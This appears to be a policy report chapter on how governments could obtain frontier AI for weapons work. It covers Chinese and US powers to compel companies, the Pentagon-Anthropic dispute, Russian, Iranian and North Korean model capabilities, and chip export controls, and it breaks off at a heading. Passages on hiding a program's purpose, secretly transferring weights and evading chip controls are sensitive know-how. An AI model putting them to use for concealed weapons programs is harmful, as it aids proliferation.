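A government with capable AI companies at home can usually pay for their help instead of waiting for someone to publish a model. If a company refuses, the government can turn to a competitor, threaten the company's other business, or try to order it to comply. These methods suit weapons programs that the government openly admits to, but they are riskier for secret ones because every engineer who learns about the program could expose it.

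### Contracts, shares, licences and laboratories

A government can buy access to a hosted model, a copy to run on its own machines, or the time of the company's engineers. It can also gain influence by owning part of a company. In 2021, a Chinese state entity bought 1% of ByteDance's main domestic subsidiary, which came with a board seat. Most large Chinese companies also have a Communist Party committee. In Russia and Iran, the state controls or strongly influences the main developers.

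Licensing gives officials another way to apply pressure, since a company that needs permission to release a product has good reason to cooperate. Remler (2026) writes in *Red Lines*, a report for the Washington think tank CNAS, that developers in China must register public-facing AI products and pass a security assessment before release. Remler adds that Chinese rules give the authorities access to training data and model parameters. The June 2026 export order gave American officials similar leverage over Anthropic.

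Joint research can transfer knowledge without the state ordering a company to share it. Tsinghua University, a leading centre of AI research, has cooperation agreements with two state-owned groups that make missiles and spacecraft. A researcher there could work on civilian AI and a defence project at the same time.

### What China's National Intelligence Law requires

Article 7 of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) requires any organisation or citizen to help with state intelligence work, as the law provides, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies demand this help. Anyone who obstructs them can face up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution in serious cases.

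The law also requires agencies to respect people's lawful rights and forbids them to exceed their powers or disclose trade secrets. Companies and individuals can file complaints about abuses, and the state must compensate them for property they lose by helping.

The duty is also limited to intelligence work. The law applies to the state security, police and military intelligence agencies, so a warhead laboratory could not invoke it just to get a better model. A military intelligence agency could perhaps demand the model for its own work and then share it. That agency would answer to the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces. The Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* notes that nobody outside the commission directs military intelligence.

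Lawyers and governments disagree about how far the duty extends. *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (Tanner 2017) calls the law's obligations "ill-defined and open-ended". The US counterintelligence centre NCSC (2023) warned that Chinese laws may compel Chinese employees of American firms in China to assist intelligence work. In 2018, the telecoms company Huawei gave American regulators a legal opinion that Chinese law did not let the government force the company to plant back doors in its equipment. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that the wording mattered little because the law doesn't really constrain the Chinese government in its dealings with companies.

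Clarke's point seems right for requests that senior leaders care about, because no company could count on a Chinese court to block one. The text is more useful for understanding ordinary requests from junior officials, whom a well-connected company might be able to put off.

### Who sells AI to the Chinese military?

China's government has tried since 1978 to bring its civilian and defence industries closer together. At first, it encouraged arms manufacturers to make civilian goods. In 2007, President Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion, which also aims to get civilian companies and universities to supply the military. Xi Jinping later made it a national priority. Officials now use the term less in public, but the goal has not changed.

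*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, provides the best public evidence on the results. It covers 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2023 and 2024. The contracts went to 1,560 organisations, and the study closely examines the 338 that won at least two.

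| Organisations with at least two contracts | Number | Total reported value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that don't report state ownership | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

Firms that don't report state ownership therefore made up just over 70% of these repeat winners. This figure doesn't cover all 1,560 winners, most of which the researchers did not classify. State-owned enterprises also won more than twice as much money as the other firms, although about a quarter of the notices gave no value.

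A company that doesn't report state ownership isn't necessarily private. McFaul and colleagues relied on companies' own disclosures, and they think many that reported no state ownership almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state. For example, a former deputy director of a state aircraft design institute founded Sichuan Tengden, which sells military drones, and two regional governments invested in it.

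The dataset leaves out classified contracts, which would presumably include any work on nuclear weapons. It also uses a broad definition of AI that includes drones, robots and virtual reality. The private suppliers profiled in the study mostly sell drones, satellite-data software and combat simulators, so the study gives little evidence of how much help the military gets from the developers of frontier models.

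The military may not need those developers' cooperation. A private company from Taiyuan that is cleared for classified projects has won some of the military's largest contracts for integrating DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so another company can do this work without DeepSeek's staff.

### Can a Chinese company refuse?

Remler argues that "no Chinese company has the legal basis or political space to refuse" a request from the party. Company bosses have good reason to believe this. In November 2020, days after Jack Ma publicly criticised financial regulators, the authorities halted what would have been the largest stock market listing in history, by Ant Group, the payments company he founded.

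The procurement data suggests that the military seldom has to force anyone to work for it. McFaul and colleagues counted 3,789 organisations that bid for AI-related contracts, more than twice the number that won one. Many of the contracts are small, but a supplier that does well can be invited to bid for secret work. Military sales can also bring subsidies, and higher profits than civilian sales.

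Remler concedes that practical obstacles slow the military's adoption of civilian AI. The government creates many of them. New suppliers still face high barriers, and state-owned enterprises are protected from competition, especially for major weapons. A company also needs security clearance for classified work, and a young AI company may not want to spend time on the paperwork. These obstacles keep out companies that are willing to work with the military, so they are weak evidence that an unwilling company could refuse.

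Fear of American sanctions is a better reason for a company to hold back. Asia Times reported that in June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of companies that support the Chinese military. The list mainly affects business with the Pentagon, but being on it can worry investors and customers, and stricter sanctions could follow. ByteDance, for example, could lose the OpenAI models it buys from Microsoft. The intelligence law has also hurt Chinese companies' business. *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argues that the law made foreigners more suspicious of all Chinese companies.

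A company can reduce this risk by keeping its military work in a separate company. iFlytek, a speech recognition company, has been on the US Entity List since 2019. It reportedly sold its shares in a subsidiary, iFlytek Digital, in 2021, but iFlytek executives were among the ultimate beneficiaries of the new ownership group. The reason for the sale isn't public. iFlytek Digital then won 20 military AI contracts in two years, the most of any firm in the study that didn't report state ownership. Sanctions can also stop deterring a company once they're imposed, because it then has less to lose by taking more military work.

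No Chinese AI developer appears to have publicly refused a military request, although a company that did refuse would probably keep quiet. Remler is probably right that none could openly defy a firm demand from China's top leaders. But a reluctant company could send its weaker engineers, deliver late, or hand over a model without helping anyone use it. Officials who don't understand the technology might struggle to tell reluctance from ordinary technical trouble.

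### What could the US government compel?

The main American law for directing private industry is the Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War. Congress has extended it many times, and the extension in force in early 2026 ran until that September. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the act could support several kinds of demand on an AI company, and that the legal case gets weaker as the demands grow.

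Under the Defense Production Act, the US government can clearly require a company to fill its orders before anyone else's. For a hosted model, that would mean priority access to the service that other customers use. The president can also use the act to make companies accept contracts and to control how they allocate goods and services. The government has barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, though two administrations used these broader powers to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic.

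A demand for an existing model without the company's usage restrictions is harder to classify. The government could argue that it wants the same product on different terms, and the company could reply that it doesn't sell such a product to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the act's wording slightly favours the government.

The government's case is weakest if it wants a company to retrain a model to remove its safeguards, because the retrained model looks much more like a new product, and by default the regulations let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply. Forced retraining might also violate the company's right to free speech. In a comparable 2016 case under a different law, a judge in New York refused to make Apple help the government unlock an iPhone.

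A company that defied an order could face criminal penalties, so it would probably comply under protest and go to court at once. The government may never need to issue the order if the threat of one is enough to make the company cooperate.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Anthropic said that national security agencies used Claude for work including intelligence analysis, simulation, planning and hacking operations. Its contract barred two uses, fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, but neither restriction concerned nuclear weapons.

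In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all Pentagon AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic would not give up its two restrictions. On 24 February, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to use the Defense Production Act if the company did not agree by that Friday.

By Friday, the administration had apparently dropped that threat, Lawfare reported. Instead, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. Rozenshtein had pointed out before the deadline that it is hard to argue both that a product is a security risk and that it is so essential that the government must force its maker to supply it.

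Losing the Pentagon as a customer cost Anthropic little. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) compares the $200 million contract with Anthropic's annualised revenue, which was $14 billion in February and more than $47 billion in May. The order to contractors threatened Anthropic much more, because it could have driven away large companies that also sell to the military. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business.

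Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had issued his designations under two different laws. A federal judge in San Francisco blocked one designation in March. In August, the judge struck down both that designation and the order to contractors, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority took seriously Hegseth's argument that a model with too many restrictions could shut down during a military operation. The Pentagon can therefore keep Anthropic's products out of its own systems.

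Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree.

Anthropic refused in public, kept its restrictions and won part of its case, which is hard to imagine in China. But the Pentagon also got most of what it wanted, because by 1 May eight companies, including xAI and Google, had agreed to supply AI for its classified systems. A government with several capable developers can replace one that refuses. If it had only one, that company could bargain harder, and the government would have a stronger reason to compel it.

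Employees can also refuse to help. In 2018, thousands of Google's staff protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and Google did not renew it. Google later agreed to work on classified systems, which suggests that the effects of such protests may not last.

### Commercial models in nuclear laboratories

The United States designs and maintains its nuclear weapons at three laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. In January 2025, OpenAI announced it would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for scientists at all three laboratories. Los Alamos planned to move Venado to a classified network. OpenAI said the nuclear work would focus on reducing the risk of war and securing nuclear materials and weapons, and that some of its researchers with security clearances would advise on safety. Later that year, Anthropic made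 Claude available to Lawrence Livermore's roughly 10,000 staff.

Neither company has described a model helping to design a warhead. The United States has not tested a nuclear explosive since 1992, so its laboratories rely on simulation and old test records to judge whether the weapons still work. A model that can repair scientific code and search decades of reports could save their staff a lot of time, even if it contributes nothing to the physics.

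The Los Alamos arrangement gives a state program most of the advantages of the other routes. The laboratory gets a leading company's model without stealing it, and can use it with secret data on a network that the company can't monitor. The company's engineers can help if something goes wrong. This is possible because the American nuclear program operates openly.

France has a similar option. In January 2026, its armed forces ministry announced an agreement that gives the military access to models from the French company Mistral. The agreement also covers public bodies such as the atomic energy commission (CEA), whose military division designs French warheads. Mistral's models are weaker than the best American ones, but no foreign government can switch them off. Britain is in a more awkward position because its best-known AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company.

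### What compulsion gives a secret program

A government can't announce a contract for an illegal weapon. American law makes developing a biological weapon a crime, so an order openly asking for help with one would give a company strong reason to challenge it in court. Even in China, which denies having a biological weapons program, officials would want to hide the purpose of such a request from a company's lawyers and managers.

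Each person who knows about a secret program adds to the risk of exposure. Suppose each has a 0.1% chance per year of exposing it, by defecting, talking carelessly or working for a foreign intelligence service. If five engineers know for five years, the chance that at least one exposes it is about 2.5%. With 20 engineers, it is about 10%, and with 200, about 63%. These figures are illustrative, and real risks vary a lot from person to person. AI engineers may be riskier than most because many have studied abroad, have friends at foreign companies and could easily find work in another country.

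Biopreparat, part of the Soviet biological weapons program, shows that even a very large organisation can keep its purpose secret for years. It began work in the early 1970s and hid that purpose from most of its own researchers. Western governments had suspicions but little detail until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. A state could also hide the purpose of weapons work from AI engineers, by asking them to make a model better at chemistry or at running simulations without saying why. But the engineers would need to know what the model gets wrong, and examples of its mistakes on real weapons work might reveal the purpose.

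Handing over the weights avoids much of this problem. The government could say it wanted a copy for cyber defence or intelligence analysis, which would sound ordinary because many governments buy AI for both. Only a few employees would have to know about the transfer, and none would see what the program asked the model. If an intelligence agency made the request, the law's secrecy rules could also help keep a Chinese company's staff quiet.

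A transfer still leaves traces, because a company that guards its weights well will record who copied them and may require several people to approve each copy. Better protection against theft therefore also makes a secret transfer harder. The program's staff will want a newer model within a year or so, and repeated requests could attract attention unless they are part of a routine contract.

The program would also need its own engineers to run the model and adapt it to secret data. They would know at least as much as the company's engineers would have, so using them doesn't reduce the number of people who could leak the secret. But the program could choose them for their loyalty, watch them and restrict their travel, which would be much harder with a commercial company's employees.

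A Chinese program has less need to take any of these risks, because it can download some of the best Chinese models without telling anyone. Approaching a company would help only if the company had something unpublished, such as Alibaba's Qwen4-Max or the version of Kimi K3.1 Pro that Moonshot trained without removing cyberattack material. American companies keep their strongest models private, so an American agency would gain more from a handover.

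## Can Russia, Iran and North Korea build their own models?

Russia can train a large language model from scratch, though its best one is probably a year or more behind the leading American models. Iranian developers have adapted small foreign models. North Korea has not publicly shown that it can do either. All three could probably run a good open-weight model for a few dozen scientists, which is the ability that matters most to a weapons program.

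### Training, adapting and running

Adapting a model is a middle option between training one from scratch and running an existing one. The developer takes someone else's weights and continues the training on new material, such as another language or a laboratory's archive. Training from scratch starts with random weights and takes engineers who know how to keep a huge run from failing.

Adapting a finished model takes far less computing than training one from scratch. Sber, Russia's largest bank, planned to train its GigaChat 4 model on about 20 trillion tokens. If a weapons laboratory trained the finished model further on a billion tokens of its own reports, or about two million pages, one pass through them would take roughly 1/20,000 as much computing. The laboratory would need two servers to run the model.

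| | Train a large model from scratch | Adapt an open-weight model | Run an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Shown | Shown with large models | Shown, as a commercial service |
| Iran | Not shown | Shown with small models | Shown with small models, likely with large ones |
| North Korea | Not shown | Not shown, but plausible | Not shown, but likely |

### Sber and the companies that start from Qwen

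The Russian state controls Sber, which released GigaChat 4 with open weights on 26 November 2026. The model has 708 billion parameters and uses about 41 billion of them for each token, as Antipov reports in *Сбер выпустил ИИ-монстра с 708 млрд параметров. Забрать его может любой* (2026). Experts estimate that development cost 4 to 6 billion roubles, according to Vedomosti's *«Сбер» представит крупнейшую российскую языковую модель в конце ноября* (2026). That is very roughly $50 to $80 million, while a leading system costs hundreds of millions.

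Observers disagree about whether Russian companies train any models from scratch. The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* argues that they lack the chips, and cites a report that Sber's models are Chinese ones with extra training. Sber's developers say in salute-developers' *GigaChat 3 Ultra & Lightning* that they used no foreign base weights for the previous generation of their models. The exiled newspaper Novaya Gazeta Europe tested the main Russian models and concluded that all except GigaChat were built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026).

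The evidence suggests that Sber trained GigaChat 4 itself. Sber also published the base model and intermediate results from training, which would make it easier to detect if it had started from another developer's model. It borrowed published designs, including a DeepSeek method for handling long texts, but a developer who copies a design still has to do all the training.

Other Russian companies have good reason to start from Qwen. Yandex, which runs Russia's main search engine, says in its documentation that starting from Qwen's weights made training its Alice model about ten times faster. T-Bank, a private bank, says building on existing models saves up to 90% of the cost.

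Russian customers also use foreign models directly. In the first half of 2026, Yandex's own models processed 54% of the tokens on its business platform, according to Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026). Qwen handled 21.2%, DeepSeek 13.5% and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 7.5%. OpenAI does not sell its hosted models in Russia.

### How good is the best Russian model?

Two days after GigaChat 4's release, no outside evaluator had tested it, according to *Russia's Sber Releases GigaChat 4* (Faisal, 2026), so the available scores come from Sber. A comparison with DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash shows that they are very uneven.

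| Test | GigaChat 4 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (computer tasks through a command line) | 71.3% | 61.8% |
| DeepSWE (long software projects) | 35.4% | 74.3% |
| HLE (hard scientific and academic questions) | 23.9% | 43.4% |

The low score on academic questions would matter more to a weapons laboratory than to a bank. Sber also compared GigaChat 4 with models from Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral, but not with Kimi K3, one of the strongest open-weight models. GigaChat 4's composite score on the tests put it in the leading group of the models Sber chose, according to ITWeb's *GigaChat 4, Kandinsky 6.5 and other AI initiatives* (2026).

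One way to estimate the lag is to find when an American model first had similar scores. GigaChat 4 solved 80.9% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached the same score a year earlier, in November 2025. GigaChat 4's score on HLE is close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025. These comparisons suggest a lag of 12 to 15 months, although the companies did not run the tests in exactly the same way. The true lag is probably longer, because these are well-known public tests.

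Earlier results also give reason for caution. Sber's closed GigaChat 2 Max scored 87% on a programming test on which its open-weight relative scored 38%, a difference Clark (2025) found suspicious in *Import AI 417*. Clark co-founded Anthropic, a competitor, but the gap is unusually large. GigaChat 2 Max was then sixth on MERA, a Russian-language benchmark. By March 2026, the newer GigaChat 3.1 Ultra was 22nd, which suggests foreign models had improved faster even in Russian.

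Sber was also slow to publish a model that reasons step by step. It released its first open one in September 2026, according to Vedomosti's *«Сбер» выпустил первую в России открытую модель ИИ с режимом рассуждений* (2026), 20 months after DeepSeek published R1. Sber called it the only Russian open model of this kind. But *T-pro 2.0* (2026) had already described an open-weight reasoning model that T-Bank built on Qwen, so Sber's claim is true only if models built on Qwen don't count as Russian.

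A Russian weapons laboratory that wanted the best model it could run would therefore choose a Chinese one. GigaChat 4 would appeal mainly to a laboratory that did not trust Chinese weights.

### Russia's chips, electricity and staff

A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per active parameter per token. For GigaChat 4, that gives an estimated 5 × 10^24 operations, which about 2,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could perform in about ten weeks. Sber may have used different chips or taken longer.

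Sber could plausibly have assembled that many chips before smuggling became harder. The United States has banned the sale of advanced AI chips to Russia since 2022, yet Sber's MERA entry for GigaChat 3.1 Ultra lists 32 H100s. According to Novaya Gazeta's figures, grey-market imports fell from thousands of servers in 2024 to dozens in 2026. If those figures are right, Russia may be able to train another model of this size with the chips it has, but would struggle to train one ten times larger.

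Official trade figures show that Russia's imports of graphics processors and other AI-related chips were 84% lower in 2024 than before the war, according to the Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling*. The figure misses some shipments through third countries, which may be why it seems inconsistent with the thousands of smuggled servers.

T-invariant's *“Sovereign” AI on Chinese Chips* describes how Moscow State University got around the ban by buying Nvidia parts for its MSU-270 supercomputer through a Chinese company. The tender documents listed everything under an invented brand, Solar Peak. The machine is used only for AI, and scientists at the university told T-invariant that only a small group of insiders has access. There is no public evidence that any of these insiders work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, but the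 case shows that a state institution can obtain a large AI system and keep its use private.

Most Russian companies have much weaker equipment. They most often use Nvidia's A4000 graphics card, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia is not even a contender in the global AI race* (2026). The A4000 has 16 gigabytes of memory, a fifth as much as an H100.

Russia is trying to replace Nvidia with Chinese suppliers. According to Reuters, Sber's chief executive, German Gref, said in May 2026 that he hoped to run GigaChat on Chinese chips, but ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba were competing for the same ones. VTB, another Russian bank, began installing Chinese graphics processors in March. An engineer told T-invariant that running existing models on Chinese chips is quite feasible, but creating new models is much harder because the software needs so much adjustment.

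Russian-made chips won't help soon, because Baikal, a Russian designer, expects to launch AI chips only around 2029 or 2030. Russia plans to master 28-nanometre production, a technology from 2011, by 2030, according to Jamestown's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*.

Money and electricity also limit large training runs. Russian companies together have $1.5 to $2.5 billion for AI hardware, while the four largest American buyers planned to spend more than $600 billion in 2026. bne IntelliNews puts the capacity of all Russian data centres at 1.2 to 1.7 gigawatts, and The Russia Program puts it at 2.6. Even 2.6 gigawatts is only twice what one xAI site near Memphis already uses. Utilities around Moscow are refusing to connect new data centres.

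Russia has also lost many of the people it would need. The digital development minister said about 100,000 IT specialists left in 2022. Mironenko's *How Russia is losing the AI race* cites a source who said that several important members of Yandex's language model team had gone abroad, some to OpenAI. Moscow State University opened an AI faculty in 2026, but its first intake is only 72 students.

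Russia still has enough specialists to train a model like GigaChat 4, but a secretive agency may still struggle to use one. *Russian Security Service Planned AI Tool to Track Media* (Feoktistov and Koroleva, 2026) describes leaked documents showing that the FSB, Russia's security service, commissioned an AI assistant to search media reports and restricted databases. The contractor never delivered a working system. A weapons laboratory that relied on a similar contractor could have the same problem.

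### What the Russian state plans

President Putin said in 2026 that Russia is one of only three countries able to develop their own models for sensitive work such as government and defence, according to Euronext. The law he signed in July is less ambitious, because it recognises "national" models as well as "sovereign" ones, which a Russian developer must be able to reproduce completely. The draft let developers of national models build on foreign open-licence models such as Qwen and DeepSeek, according to the law firm Denuo, and the Atlantic Council describes the same allowance in the final law.

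Both kinds must run in Russian-owned data centres in Russia. The state therefore seems to care more about where a model runs and who controls it than about who first trained it. A weapons laboratory would probably take the same view.

### Iran

The best-documented Iranian language models are small adaptations of foreign ones. In early 2024, researchers at the University of Tehran released PersianMind. They added 10,000 Persian tokens to the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 2 and trained the model further on about 2 billion tokens of Persian text. The company Part AI built its Dorna models on Llama 3. These models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, about a hundredth as many as GigaChat 4, and can run on a good gaming computer.

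Iranian researchers have also trained language models from scratch, but much smaller ones. ParsBERT, from 2020, can sort and label Persian text but can't hold a conversation. No Iranian developer appears to have published a large model trained from scratch.

The adapted models are also weak by international standards. The Khayyam Challenge, published in 2024, tested models on about 20,000 questions from Persian exams, and GPT-4 did much better than PersianMind. PersianMind's developers gave it some fluency in Persian, but the underlying model was too small to compete on knowledge and reasoning. An Iranian scientist who reads English would get more from a recent Chinese open-weight model.

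In March 2025, Iran's government presented a prototype of a national AI platform, developed with Sharif University of Technology in Tehran. Officials said it used open-source technology and would keep working if the country lost its internet connection. They planned a final version for March 2026. No independent test of the platform seems to be public, so it is unclear how good it is or which foreign models it relies on.

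There is no reliable public count of Iran's AI chips. American law bars their sale to Iran, but Iranian buyers have long obtained restricted electronics through intermediaries, often in the Gulf. Iran's known public supercomputers are small. Simorgh, which Amirkabir University opened in 2021, could perform about 0.56 quadrillion calculations a second, roughly what one server with eight H100s can do at the same precision. A military computing centre might have better equipment and would have good reason to keep it secret.

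Iran trains excellent engineers, but many of the best leave for Europe and North America. Kiselev's *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race* (2026) describes a technology boom in Iran in the 2010s, when sanctions kept out foreign competitors and local versions of Amazon and Uber grew quickly. Members of the elite then seized the successful companies, and many founders gave up. That history probably makes it harder for Iran to produce a private AI company like DeepSeek.

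The wars of 2025 and 2026 added to these problems. During the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025, Iran cut most of its population off from the international internet. It did so again during mass protests in January 2026 and after new American and Israeli strikes began at the end of February. During these shutdowns, Iranian developers could not reliably download new models or reach foreign colleagues. Electricity was already short, with regular blackouts in summer.

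A shutdown does not affect a model a laboratory has already downloaded. Shutdowns may even encourage managers to keep a downloaded model, because staff who relied on foreign services would suddenly need a replacement. The government can also exempt its own institutions, as it has exempted favoured users before.

Israel killed at least 14 nuclear scientists and engineers in June 2025. A language model could not replace what they knew but never wrote down, or rebuild the enrichment plants that the strikes damaged. For Iran's nuclear program, these losses matter far more than whether its best model is six months or two years behind.

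### North Korea

Nearly everything known about North Korean AI comes from state media, scientific papers and sanctions investigators. Any judgment about what the country can do with large language models is therefore mostly inference.

North Korea's published AI research deals with narrower systems than large language models. In 2024, Hyuk Kim of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research centre, reviewed this work and found studies on nuclear reactor safety, wargaming and surveillance. Some North Korean researchers had worked with colleagues in China. Nobody outside the country appears to have documented a large language model trained there, but North Korea publishes selectively, and a military model would probably stay secret.

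North Korea has long had capable programmers. In the 2000s, a North Korean program won an international computer Go tournament in Japan several years in a row, and the country's students do well in mathematics and programming competitions. Thousands of its IT workers do remote jobs for foreign companies under false identities. Training a language model takes different skills, but a good programmer can learn to run or adapt one from public instructions.

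Some North Koreans have learned these skills abroad, mostly in China. In 2016, the UN Security Council suspended most scientific cooperation with people North Korea sponsors, though joint papers continued to appear. The treaty that Russia and North Korea signed in June 2024 names AI among the fields for cooperation. There is no public evidence that Russia has supplied AI chips or trained model developers under the treaty, and Russia has few chips to spare.

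North Korea has enough money to build its own model. A UN panel estimated that its IT workers earn $250 million to $600 million a year, and the Bybit theft alone brought in more than twice the top of that range. About 250 AI servers, enough to train GigaChat 4 in ten weeks, might cost $100 million. They would draw roughly 2.5 megawatts before cooling, which even North Korea's poor grid could supply to a favoured site.

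North Korea probably could not train a competitive model soon. Money would be less of an obstacle than buying 2,000 banned chips without anyone noticing and finding people who have managed a training run of that size. No public evidence shows that North Korea has the chips or the people.

Running a model is much easier than building one. Two H100 servers draw about 20 kilowatts, as much as ten electric kettles. A buyer in China could obtain them through the kind of intermediaries North Korea uses for other goods, and a North Korean IT worker abroad could download a model and send it home on a portable drive. None of this has been publicly confirmed, but each step is easier than operations North Korea has already carried out.

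### Does the gap matter to a weapons laboratory?

Kiselev argues that war, sanctions, emigration and weak property rights have left Russia out of the AI race, and that a Russian OpenAI is "nothing but a pipe dream". Jamestown estimates that Russia is three to five years behind in AI. An essay from the Indian think tank Gateway House argues instead that sanctions pushed Russia towards self-reliance, and cites Russia's own language models as proof.

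GigaChat 4 suggests that three to five years overstates how far Russia's models lag, though Russia is further behind than that in making chips. But Russia is less self-reliant than has been argued. Sber trained its model using borrowed designs and probably American chips, and most of its competitors didn't train theirs from scratch.

The Russia Program points out that open-weight models run locally, so nobody abroad can switch them off. According to KCSI, a Russian military intelligence hacking unit relied on an open-weight Qwen model. Sanctions have hurt these countries' chances of producing a leading AI company, but that matters less for weapons work, because a laboratory can use open-weight models from elsewhere.

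Russia's weapons laboratories already know how to keep computers isolated from the internet. In 2018, the authorities arrested engineers at the nuclear weapons centre in Sarov for trying to mine cryptocurrency on its supercomputer, which was supposed to stay offline. Their attempt to connect it to the internet reportedly alerted the centre's security staff. Russian laboratories could plausibly run a language model offline under the same rules.

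Russia would benefit most from training an existing model on secret data, because the Soviet Union carried out 715 nuclear tests and left a large archive of results. North Korea has tested six times and Iran never has, so they have much less of this data. They would benefit mainly from a model's general abilities in code, mathematics and scientific literature, which require no further training.

Training a model from scratch would mostly give a laboratory more confidence that no foreign agency had planted flaws in the weights. Only Russia has shown it can get that assurance, and the resulting model would be weaker in science. Comparing answers from different countries' models would be a cheaper check, and all three countries could do it.

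The shortage of chips would matter more if a laboratory wanted to run thousands of AI agents for weeks to test designs or rewrite simulation code. Russia could probably supply a priority project by taking chips from its banks. Iran and North Korea would have to buy many more, and each extra shipment would give customs officers and intelligence agencies another chance to detect the purchases.

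## Do chip export controls limit weapons-relevant AI?

Chip export controls slow the training of frontier models in China and limit how many users Chinese companies can serve. They hardly affect a few dozen weapons scientists running a downloaded model, because those scientists need only a few dozen chips and smugglers have probably moved hundreds of thousands. The controls may affect weapons programs more by making Chinese developers release new models less often, since programs in other countries depend on the open-weight ones.

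### What the controls cover

In October 2022, the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell the most powerful AI chips to China, along with much of the equipment for making them. It identified the chips by their processing power and how fast they exchange data with each other. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026), a critique of the policy, says the rules aimed to slow China's military modernisation.

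Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which exchanged data more slowly than the banned chips but calculated about as fast. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Commerce banned both chips in October 2023. It also extended its controls on chipmaking equipment, which had covered China and Macau, to 21 other countries under American arms embargoes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips even to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Commerce confirmed in May 2026 that this still applied, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026).

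Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had about 15% of the arithmetic power of the H200, Nvidia's unrestricted chip of the same period. But it had very fast memory, which matters a lot for inference, when a finished model generates answers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s before the US government stopped the sales in April 2025, and argues that the H20 may be better than the H100 at inference. The controls therefore allowed a chip well suited to running a downloaded model, which is what a weapons program would most want to do with one.

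The government let H20 sales resume that summer for a share of the revenue, and in December 2025 it approved the much stronger H200 on similar terms. Since January 2026, Commerce has reviewed H200 applications case by case instead of refusing them by default, according to Baker McKenzie. Exporters must confirm the chips will not go to weapons-related users. They must also show that the total processing power they send won't exceed half of what American customers receive, according to ArentFox Schiff. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November.

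The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration never enforced, would have extended the controls to most of the world. Countries that were neither close allies nor adversaries could each have imported advanced chips equivalent to roughly 50,000 H100s between 2025 and 2027, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025). Morrison Foerster reports that Commerce formally removed most of the rule, including the entry for model weights, in November 2026.

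### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that can't import a chip can rent one in another country. Until November 2026 this was generally legal as long as the chip's owner was not Chinese. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware and rented much of it to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, according to Grunewald. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, put China's rented foreign computing power in 2026 at the equivalent of about 1 million H100s and forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

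That forecast came a few weeks before Commerce restricted the practice. Under the rule that took effect on 19 November, a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes. BIS, Commerce's export control bureau, said the rule should stop companies getting around the limits on physical shipments. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Suppliers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exception for some American-owned customers.

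The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, Commerce's measure of chip power. Rhodium Group converts that to about 760 H100s. Commerce adds together data centres that work as a single system, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting one large job between linked buildings. But a customer that wanted 30 chips would be far below the limit.

### How many chips do smugglers move?

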